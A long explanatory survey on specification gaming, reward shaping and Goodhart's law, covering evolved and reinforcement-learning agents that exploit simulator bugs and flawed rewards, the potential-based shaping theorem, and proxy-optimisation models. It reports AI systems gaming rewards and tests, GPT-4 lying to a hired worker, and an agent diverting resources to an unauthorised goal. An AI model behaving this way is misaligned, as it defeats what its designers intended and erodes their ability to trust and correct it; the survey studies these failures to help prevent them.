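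Ofria changed the test inputs so that they varied just as they did in the main environment. The organisms could no longer recognise the test, but some evolved to perform only part of the time the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent while the experiment ran and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This repair agrees with Russell and Norvig's advice, because he measured what he cared about in the environment where it mattered instead of relying on a test. He could do so because the whole experiment took place inside his computer.

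### Faults in the simulator

Designers usually train agents in simulators, which are faster and cheaper than the real world but only imitate it. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and software controls the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but he had near-perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

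He could find no error in the evolutionary program, so he began to suspect the simulator. The evolved software was applying enormous forces. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over, so it sometimes recorded a huge force as zero. Zero force meant no stress, so the software got a perfect score for applying forces that would have killed a real pilot.

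Lehman and colleagues describe several more cases of this kind, including two from Sims's work with simulated creatures.

| Task | Fault in the simulator | Behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures evolve to swim fast | Small errors in the calculated motion built up during rapid movement | They twitched small body parts and shot through the water | Sims corrected the physics |
| Creatures evolve to jump | An error in the code for collisions | They knocked two of their own corners together, which threw them into the air | Sims corrected the collision code |
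| Soft robots evolve to move fast | The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells | They shrank to a few cells, sank into the ground between steps and moved along as the simulator pushed them out | More damping on the ground, a larger minimum size and a new way to calculate the time step |
| Robots in the game *NERO* learn to get around walls | A little-known bug in the game engine | They wiggled up the walls and over the top | The developers closed the loophole |

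Not every repair ended the problem. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy formula as the fitness function. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the formula to prevent this, but the program found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

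Agents trained by reinforcement learning also find such faults. In an OpenAI experiment published in 2020, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, walls and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. In an early version, the playground had no edges, and the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

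The agents then learned to build shelters and to use ramps to get over the walls, the sort of strategies the researchers had hoped for. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game.

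In all these cases, the designers rewarded roughly what they wanted. A plane that stops gently is a good result, and so is a hider that nobody can see. But the simulator let agents reach these results in ways that would not work in the real world, or that the researchers had wrongly assumed were impossible. The advice is about what to reward, so it does not help with such faults.

Following the advice can even lead agents from one loophole to another. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about StarCraft experiments in which his team removed the intermediate rewards, including one for damage that the agents had exploited by letting shields recover. Rewards rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight, but they had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units,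 and it was fairly good at winning battles. The designers had to change how the simulator handled its boundaries to prevent the takeover.

Krakovna and colleagues think such cases matter outside simulators, though some people dismiss them because the real world has no bugs in its physics. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, and that designers will make false assumptions about the real world too. They imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. If it has one, a capable enough agent might find and use it.

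One of the oldest cases on record involved real hardware. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, out of transistors and switches. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits normally need to keep time. Their fitness function rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, for having a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and for being steady.

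One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. It was working as a radio, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The researchers had assumed that the signal would have to come from the circuit. They measured the output for two-thousandths of a second, and the computers' signals were steady enough over that time to score well. Measuring for longer would have exposed this circuit, but not one that picked up a steadier signal.

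### How strong the evidence is

The collections show that specification gaming happens with very different methods. Sims's creatures evolved to fall over in the early 1990s, and decades later reinforcement learning agents that could alter their own bodies grew long legs and did the same. But the collections can't show how common gaming is, because their editors chose the cases for being surprising. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially ones that might seem unsafe, so people had little reason to send in reward functions that worked. Almost all of the cases also come from games, simulators and laboratories, where a designer loses little by trying a careless reward.

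Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution probably surprises people most often because the actual fitness function differs from the intended one. This may be true, but the claim covers only surprises, not all experiments. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Each loophole looks obvious once explained, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the designers were careless.

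A few studies count failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the reward functions that two systems, Eureka and URDP, had produced with the help of language models for 20 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects. Agents earned high rewards while failing the task under 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's. These rates warrant some caution because the paper proposes a rival method, which gave the researchers a reason to look hard for faults in the other two. The rates are also weak evidence about reward functions that people write by hand, or about other tasks.

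*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed reward functions in four simulated environments, training agents on them and scoring the results with the true reward. Because the researchers chose the flaws, the number of failures is not a base rate either. Their classification of the flaws shows a gap in the collections. It distinguishes rewards that use a different quantity to capture the same concept, measure the right quantity in too small an area, or include the right quantities with the wrong weights.

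The Roomba's bumpers are a clear case of measuring too small an area, but none of the cases in this section is simply a matter of wrong weights. The paper's example of wrong weights is a traffic system that should keep travel times low and also limit acceleration, to reduce carbon emissions. If the designer gives acceleration too little weight, traffic will flow but emissions will be somewhat too high, and the failure will be too undramatic for people to retell. Mistakes of this kind may well be more common than boats going in circles, but few of them would appear in the collections.

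Some recorded cases may also not be gaming in the strict sense. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes a small simulated world with a goal and several pits. When falling into a pit earned a reward of 5, the agent headed for the pits, and the authors took this for reward hacking. They then calculated the best possible policy and found that the agent would have earned more by avoiding the pits. It had settled for a nearby reward because it had not finished learning. Falling in became the best policy only when the pit was worth more than about 7.8. At a reward of 20, the agent went for the nearest pit in all ten training runs, which was the best policy under that reward.

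More or better training could fix an agent that has not finished learning, but an agent that behaves the same way because its reward is wrong needs a different reward. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the intended behaviour would have scored higher. OpenAI could say that it would not have in CoastRunners. The answer is less clear for the NetHack agents. Their score also gave points for going deeper into the dungeon, so they may have camped because they were not good enough to do anything better.

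A Minecraft agent probably belongs with the unfinished learners. Researchers at OpenAI trained it first on videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the window at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory, although the player has not made it and can't use it. The agent learned to collect rewards this way. Without a real crafting table, it could not make the tools that would have earned it much more later. Another version of the agent, which had also trained on videos of the first few minutes of play, learned to make the items properly. Dharna and colleagues explain that an agent that can already reach the later rewards earns less if it uses the trick.

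Stories also change as people retell them. Dharna and colleagues correct one about GPT-4, a language model that persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account, although the model did invent the lie that it had poor eyesight. Press reports presented the episode as the model's own initiative. The Roomba story rests on a single post by the person who did the experiment.

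One of the most widely repeated examples of specification gaming never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing at the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After further training penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to contact it. News outlets around the world reported the test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run the simulation.

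## When do rewards for intermediate steps change what the agent learns?

Designers often reward an agent for progress, because an agent that earns reward only for the final result may never reach it and so learn nothing. But the extra reward can make some other behaviour earn more than the one the designers wanted. A theorem from 1999 describes one kind of extra reward that never does this, whatever the task, though this kind of reward does not correct mistakes in the original reward function.

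### Why designers reward progress

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than usual. If every attempt earns nothing, training doesn't reinforce any of them, so the agent doesn't improve. This is why the Lego arm made no progress when only the finished stack earned reward.

Language models run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training them by reinforcement learning, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real bugs from software projects. The algorithm learned by comparing several attempts at the same bug, but in nearly every group all the attempts failed, so it had nothing to learn from. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward had not risen after 146 training steps.

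The agent's initial success rate therefore matters a great deal. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on a model that solves puzzles by generating video. In one experiment, the model earned 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

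Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress to the reward for the result. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) describes a program that looks for short quantum circuits by turning one grid of zeros and ones into another. An untrained model would have no chance of reaching the target grid, so the designers based the reward at each step on how many entries still differed from it. They saw a risk that the program would become greedy, always taking the step that looked best at the moment and missing shorter circuits, so they added a second training phase that rewarded only reaching the target.

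Extra rewards don't always help a model start learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained language models to find paths through networks of connected points. When a model never produced a correct answer, none of the methods they tried helped it learn, including some that gave more frequent rewards. The model did learn when they added easier problems to the training set, without changing the algorithm. They had to write their own versions of several methods because the official code was unavailable, so the original versions might have done better.

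### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

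*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example. Suppose the bicycle moves along a short line of positions. Each step loses 1 point, except the last step, into the goal, which earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. With no time limit and no discounting, the agent can repeat this to earn unlimited points, so it does better by never reaching the goal.

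Bonuses can also fail without any loop. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a large bonus for correct answers with very short reasoning led a language model to skip the reasoning and guess.

### The theorem and its proof

A designer could fix Klassen's bicycle by charging 3 points for every step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general rule for such charges. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward, or base reward, plus

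F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that for any function Φ, the best policies with the extra reward are the same as the best policies without it.

To see why, suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) in the second and third brackets. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends cancels. After n steps,

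return with shaping = return without shaping + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on its actions. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal after shaping.

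Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state earns a total bonus of Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the positions along the line potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still earn some extra reward with discounting, but this gives the agent no overall advantage. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is in a state with a potential of −10. If it stays there, it earns (0.9 × −10) + 10 = 1 extra point at every step, for a discounted total of 10. If it moves straight to a goal with a potential of 0, it earns 10 extra points at once and none afterward. The extra reward is worth 10 either way, so which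 choice is better depends only on the base reward.

Ng and colleagues also prove that the form is necessary, though in a limited sense. According to the restatement in *Robusta* (2021), for any extra reward that lacks this form, there is an environment and a base reward for which no policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it.

Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. If Klassen's designer had added 1 point for each step forward instead of 3, the agent would have lost 1 point overall by going forward and back, and it would have done best to ride straight to the goal. But to know this, the designer would need to know how many points each step loses and where it leads, while a reward based on potentials is safe without that knowledge.

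Knowing a little about the environment is usually not enough to make other bonuses safe. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider a designer who knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumping to a distant square on a grid. They prove that potentials are still the only form of extra reward that is always safe if the designer cannot rule out that the agent can choose which of the possible next states it enters.

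### A charge for dumping dirt

The same method can stop the vacuum cleaner from earning points by dumping dirt and sucking it up again. Let Φ be minus the number of units of dirt on the floor, with no discounting. The agent earns a point when it sucks up a unit, which raises Φ by 1, and loses a point when it dumps a unit, which lowers Φ by 1. Moving and waiting earn nothing, so the agent gains no points overall by repeating the cycle.

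If the agent could not put dirt on the floor, a point for each unit sucked up would already have the form the theorem requires, because only sucking would change Φ. Since the agent can also dump dirt, the reward needs the penalty for dumping to have that form.

Over the whole shift the extra rewards add up to

dirt at the start − dirt at the end = 2 − dirt at the end.

An agent that cleans both squares and stops still earns 2 points. An agent that alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it back on square A for all 480 minutes finishes with both squares dirty and now earns 0 points instead of 240.

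The total no longer depends on when the agent cleans. An agent that does nothing for 477 minutes and cleans both squares in the last three also earns 2 points, although the floor has been dirty for almost eight hours. At one point per clean square per minute, this agent would earn 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, while one that cleans immediately would earn 958. Discounting would give the agent some reason to clean early. Without it, the penalty for dumping gives the agent no more reason to clean early than a single inspection at the end of the shift does.

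### The end of an episode

The vacuum example also breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The shift ends after 480 steps and there is no discounting, so the potential of the final state does not shrink to zero. The agent has no other reward, so this final potential is its only incentive to clean.

In other tasks, the final potential can lead the agent to the wrong result. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can finish in either of two states. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent earns 1,000 for finishing in the first state and 110 for the second, so it chooses the first, even though its base reward is 0. With discounting, it makes the same mistake whenever the discount factor γ is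 above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ solves this by treating Φ as zero in the state where a run stops, even if the agent has run out of time. If another run passes through that state without stopping, the designer can use the state's ordinary potential. Cancelling the extra reward on the last step is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end could then cause the same problem.

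With Φ set to zero at the end, every vacuum agent would earn exactly 2 extra points, including one that did nothing all day. The theorem implies this, since a base reward of zero gives the agent no reason to prefer any behaviour. If the base reward is one point per clean square per minute, the agent that cleans immediately earns 960 points from it and the late cleaner earns 6, and the 2 extra points don't change their order.

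Setting Φ to zero wherever a run ends may slow learning, though. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks in which only the goal earns a base reward. In these tasks, a zero Φ at the end gives all runs that miss the goal the same return, however close they came. The paper therefore allows nonzero potentials at the end of a run, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

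### Finding a useful potential

The theorem holds for any Φ, including one that leads the agent away from the goal. It covers which policies are best, but not how long an agent will take to find one.

Klassen explains that the ideal Φ(s) would be the highest return the agent can expect from state s. The expected sum of the base and extra rewards would then be zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so the agent could choose the best action by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew this function would already have solved most of the task.

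Designers therefore have to estimate it. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one, losing 1 point per step. Each attempted move worked 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They guessed the agent would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set Φ to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Few tasks have such a simple estimate. In the Lego task, the distance between the bricks is easy to calculate, but an arm may have to move away from a brick to get a better grip on it.

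Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives these extra rewards learns in the same way as one that receives only the base reward but starts with Φ as its estimate of the return from each state. Bahrpeyma warns that the result applies to agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and may not hold for neural networks.

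*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary shaping rewards with potential-based ones on a humanoid robot and finds that the potential-based ones speed up learning only slightly. Their main advantage is that the results depend much less on how large the designers make the rewards.

Some designers update Φ during training as they or the agent learn more about the task. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee can still hold if each extra reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived. The details are easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any extra reward into potential-based form. In 2022, other researchers showed that the conversion could change the best policy.

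### Errors in the base reward

The theorem's most important limit is that potential-based shaping preserves whatever the base reward favours. If OpenAI had added a potential for progress around the course to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested an agent whose shaping followed the theorem but whose base reward was deliberately wrong. The agent is a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true objective is the number of units it delivers to the bin.

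The proxy is the number of cells that a cheap sensor registers as clean. It starts at 20 and can reach 24, because the cell with the bin does not count. Covering a unit of dirt or picking it up raises the proxy by 1, and delivering the dirt adds nothing more.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies in 40-step runs on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, and ended every run with a proxy score of 24.0 and no deliveries. The other always took dirt to the bin, and averaged a proxy score of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. Their proxy scores were almost identical, even though only the second policy did most of the job.

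Osei then trained a neural network on a single layout for 500 episodes. At each step it earned the change in the proxy, plus a potential-based reward for getting closer to the next unit of dirt or to the bin. The final policy covered two units of dirt, put none in the bin and reached a proxy of 23. This is three above the starting count, although Osei's accounting for the run gives a rise of only two. The shaping could help the robot navigate, but the base reward gave it no reason to prefer putting dirt in the bin to covering it with the rug.

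To remedy this, Osei used constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to earn reward while keeping a separate cost low. The robot incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Osei subtracted twice this cost from the training reward, so covering a unit of dirt now lost a point overall. After 800 episodes, the new agent also reached a proxy of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

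Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession. Therefore

rise in the proxy = units delivered + cost.

For the new agent this gives 3 = 2 + 1. The agent covered nothing, so the cost of 1 means it was still carrying a unit at the end, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt. Osei also derives a guarantee from the equation. If a program keeps the cost of each run at or below a limit K, the robot must deliver at least as many units as the rise in the proxy minus K. The experiment used only the penalty and did not test such a limit.

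The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The new agent trained for 300 more episodes, and half of each batch of training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. This suggests that the penalty discouraged covering, but that the agent needed the demonstrations to learn to use the bin.

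Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward during training. But in the equation, the rise in the proxy minus the cost equals the number of units delivered, so anyone who can calculate the cost can also calculate the true objective. Subtracting twice the cost from the rise in the proxy leaves the units delivered minus the cost, which is the true reward with an extra penalty for cheating. Osei could write this penalty because the simulated world had only two ways to cheat and the program could detect both.

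## Why does a good measure stop tracking the goal once it is optimised?

A measure can track a goal closely for years and then stop once people use it as a target or train an agent on it. Social scientists described the problem in the 1970s, and economists later explained part of it. More recent mathematical work shows which errors in a measure do the most damage and how hard an agent can safely optimise it.

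### Targets for people and institutions

In the 1970s, several central banks set targets for the money supply, relying on a statistical relationship between money and the rest of the economy. The relationship then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He had meant the remark as a joke, and a blog post, *goodharts law* (2018), reprints his later account of it.

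Goodhart accepts in that account that the oil shock, high inflation and a property crash would have weakened the relationship anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a similar result from a comparison of developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from those they did not.

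The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997, in an article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had already gone further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), warning that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably came first.

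Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* blamed the people who set the rewards. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research, so professors sensibly focus on research and teaching suffers.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why strong pay for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. In the simplest version of their argument, a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and has no preference between drilling pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The pupils need both, so suppose the school values the week's work at

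hours of drilling × hours spent on curiosity.

The teacher splits the time evenly, as the school asks, so the week is worth 20 × 20 = 400. The school can measure test results but not curiosity, so it adds a small bonus for better results. The teacher now earns most by drilling for tests for all 40 hours, and the week is worth 40 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus might persuade the teacher to work 50 hours, but the week would still be worth nothing.

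This school is best off paying no bonus, even if the tests measure the effect of drilling perfectly. The result is so extreme because the teacher has no preference between the tasks and because drilling alone is worthless. A teacher who disliked drilling all day would respond less to a small bonus, and some bonus might then be worth paying.

The fixed salary works because the teacher is willing to do unmeasured work. An agent that learns only from its reward has no such willingness, so a designer can't lower the reward and expect it to do that work anyway. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an intermediate case, in which a firm delegates work to an AI agent whose objective includes the firm's expected profit and a score on a task that the firm's owner never authorised. The agent diverts capacity to that task until the profit lost by diverting another unit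 equals the gain in its score. The owner can decide how much capacity to hand over but can't enforce how the agent uses it.

More careful design will not always make a reward function match what its designer wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which routinely leave things out. Complete contracts are impossible or too expensive to write, some terms are too costly to enforce, and the parties often plan to renegotiate when they know more. The paper concludes that perfect reward functions are usually unachievable too, and that researchers should look for the best design given that some mismatch will remain.

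### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The *regressional* mechanism comes from noise. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a designer has nine cleaning policies, three with a true value of 0, three with 1 and three with 2. In each group, the measure is 1 too low for one policy, correct for another and 1 too high for the third.

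| Measured score | True values of the policies with that score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The errors average zero over the nine policies, but the policy with the top score has an error of +1. The designer who picks it has chosen well but will be disappointed, because it scored 3 and its true value is 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four mechanisms, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

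It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that a designer can use Bayes' rule to estimate the true value from the score. In the example, the designer would estimate that a policy scoring 3 is worth 2 and a policy scoring 2 is worth 1.5. A policy known for certain to be worth 2.5 is therefore a better choice than the one that scored 3.

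*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about noise, and that any definition wide enough to include noise would cover a great deal. The objection is reasonable, because in the table a higher score always goes with a higher average value, so the relationship between the two hasn't collapsed.

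In the *extremal* mechanism, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which people observed it. Suppose a gardening robot earns reward for each litre of water it gives a plant every week, and the plant's yearly growth in centimetres is

10x − x²,

where x is the number of litres. Gardeners have only ever given plants between 1 and 4 litres, and over that range the plants grew 9, 16, 21 and 24 centimetres. More water always meant more growth. Growth peaks at 25 centimetres with 5 litres, and a robot that gives 10 litres gets no growth at all.

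This example has no noise, so measuring the water more accurately would not help. The gardeners' rule left out the x² term, which is small when x is small. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the relationship itself changes at some point. An instrument may measure wind speed well up to its design limit but give readings that are too low beyond it. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

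The *causal* mechanism occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Pupils who understand a subject better tend to score higher on tests, but a teacher who trains them in test-taking may raise their scores without improving their understanding. A teacher could also alter the marks, much as the vacuum cleaner covers its camera with a cloth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that learns to reward length may produce longer answers that are no better.

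The *adversarial* mechanism requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story from colonial India that they say may be untrue. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again uses the same strategy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* finds this category too broad to be very useful, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms.

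Each mechanism needs a different response. A better sensor reduces noise, but doesn't help the gardening robot and gives little protection against an agent that can cover the sensor.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The gardening robot failed by producing too much of one thing. A proxy can also fail because the agent takes resources from everything the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model of a human and a robot.

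The human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources make some combinations impossible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it approaches the achievable maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

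For a case with two attributes, suppose a household has 16 litres of water a day. It uses x litres to wash the floors and y litres for drinking, and the value of the water to the household is

log₂ x + log₂ y.

At the start, the household uses 2 litres of water for cleaning the floors and 14 for drinking. Doubling the water for either use adds 1 to the total value, and halving it subtracts 1. The robot's reward is only log₂ x, the value of the clean floors, where x is the number of litres used to clean them.

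| Litres for floors | Litres for drinking | Robot's reward | Value to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 15.5 | 0.5 | 3.95 | 2.95 |
| 15.94 | 0.06 | 3.99 | −0.01 |

The robot helps at first, because the floors are short of water. A designer who stopped the test at 8 litres would conclude that the reward worked well. After that, the robot's reward grows ever more slowly, while the household's loss grows without limit as the drinking water runs out.

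Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the human's total utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the example, a tank that held back 2 litres for drinking would break the second condition, and the household would end where it started, at 4.81.

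"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' attention. In this example, whichever two of these the designers reward, the recommendation system eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

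The theorem applies to optimisation that continues indefinitely, and it doesn't give the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. It also assumes fixed limits on resources, so it wouldn't directly cover an agent that found a way to supply the household with more water.

In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study, the designer forbids the robot to change the omitted attributes, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But all 16 litres are already in use, so a robot that had to leave the drinking water alone could not improve the floors. It is also hard to tell a robot to leave many things alone when nobody has listed them.

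The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At the start, an extra litre of water is worth more on the floors than in the kitchen, so rewarding clean floors is right. Once each has 8 litres, an extra litre is worth the same in both places, and the human should stop the robot. This works if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they change its reward. If the robot can waste water, it might pour away a great deal of drinking water for a tiny improvement in the floors, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Other researchers have proposed keeping the agent uncertain about its objective from the start.

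### Which proxies are completely safe?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on competition for resources. Skalse and colleagues ask more generally when a designer can be sure that raising the proxy will never lower the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the first reward and lowers the second, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot earns a proxy reward of 1 for cleaning it and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. This proxy is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic alone, while the owner would rather have the other two rooms clean.

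Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least if the robot can't partly clean a room. Any plan with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can lose is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room gained.

Giving every room the same reward of 1 can also be safe or unsafe, depending on what the rooms are really worth. If the attic and bedroom are worth 1 and 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more proxy reward than the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but are worth less (2.5 versus 3). Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the details a proxy leaves out should not matter more in total than any single detail it includes.

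Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values all three rooms equally and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and does nothing else earns an average of 0.9 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the second behaviour to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

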